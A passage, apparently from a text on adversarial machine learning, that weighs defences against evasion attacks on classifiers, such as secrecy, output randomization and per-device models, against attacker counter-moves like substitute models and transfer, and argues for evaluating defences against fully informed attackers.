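| Use a classifier that is hard to reverse-engineer, such as an ensemble | search its outputs directly |
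| Deny access to the classifier or its training data | rely on transfer |
| Randomize the outputs | average them or take longer difference steps |

Biggio and Roli warn that such measures may not always help, citing gradient masking, which attackers can easily defeat with a substitute model. They also consider it an open question how much random outputs hinder an attacker who is training a substitute.

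An owner can keep a classifier secret, but secrecy should not replace a test of the classifier itself. Carlini and colleagues recommend evaluating a defence as if the attacker knew everything except a key whose secrecy can be justified. A classifier that passes this test also resists attackers who know less, but one that has resisted only poorly informed attackers may fail when they learn more. After the test, the owner can still hide the model. If it then leaks, the owner loses only the extra difficulty that secrecy created for attackers, as with the hardened boosted trees for MNIST.

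Secrecy is a weaker deterrent when an attacker can reuse the result. Suppose it raises the cost of finding an adversarial example from $1 to $100. This deters a fraudster who would gain $20 from one payment, but not someone who can use the same example against 1,000 identical devices at ten cents each. Giving each device a different model or key would make the attacker pay again for each one, provided that the examples don't transfer between them.
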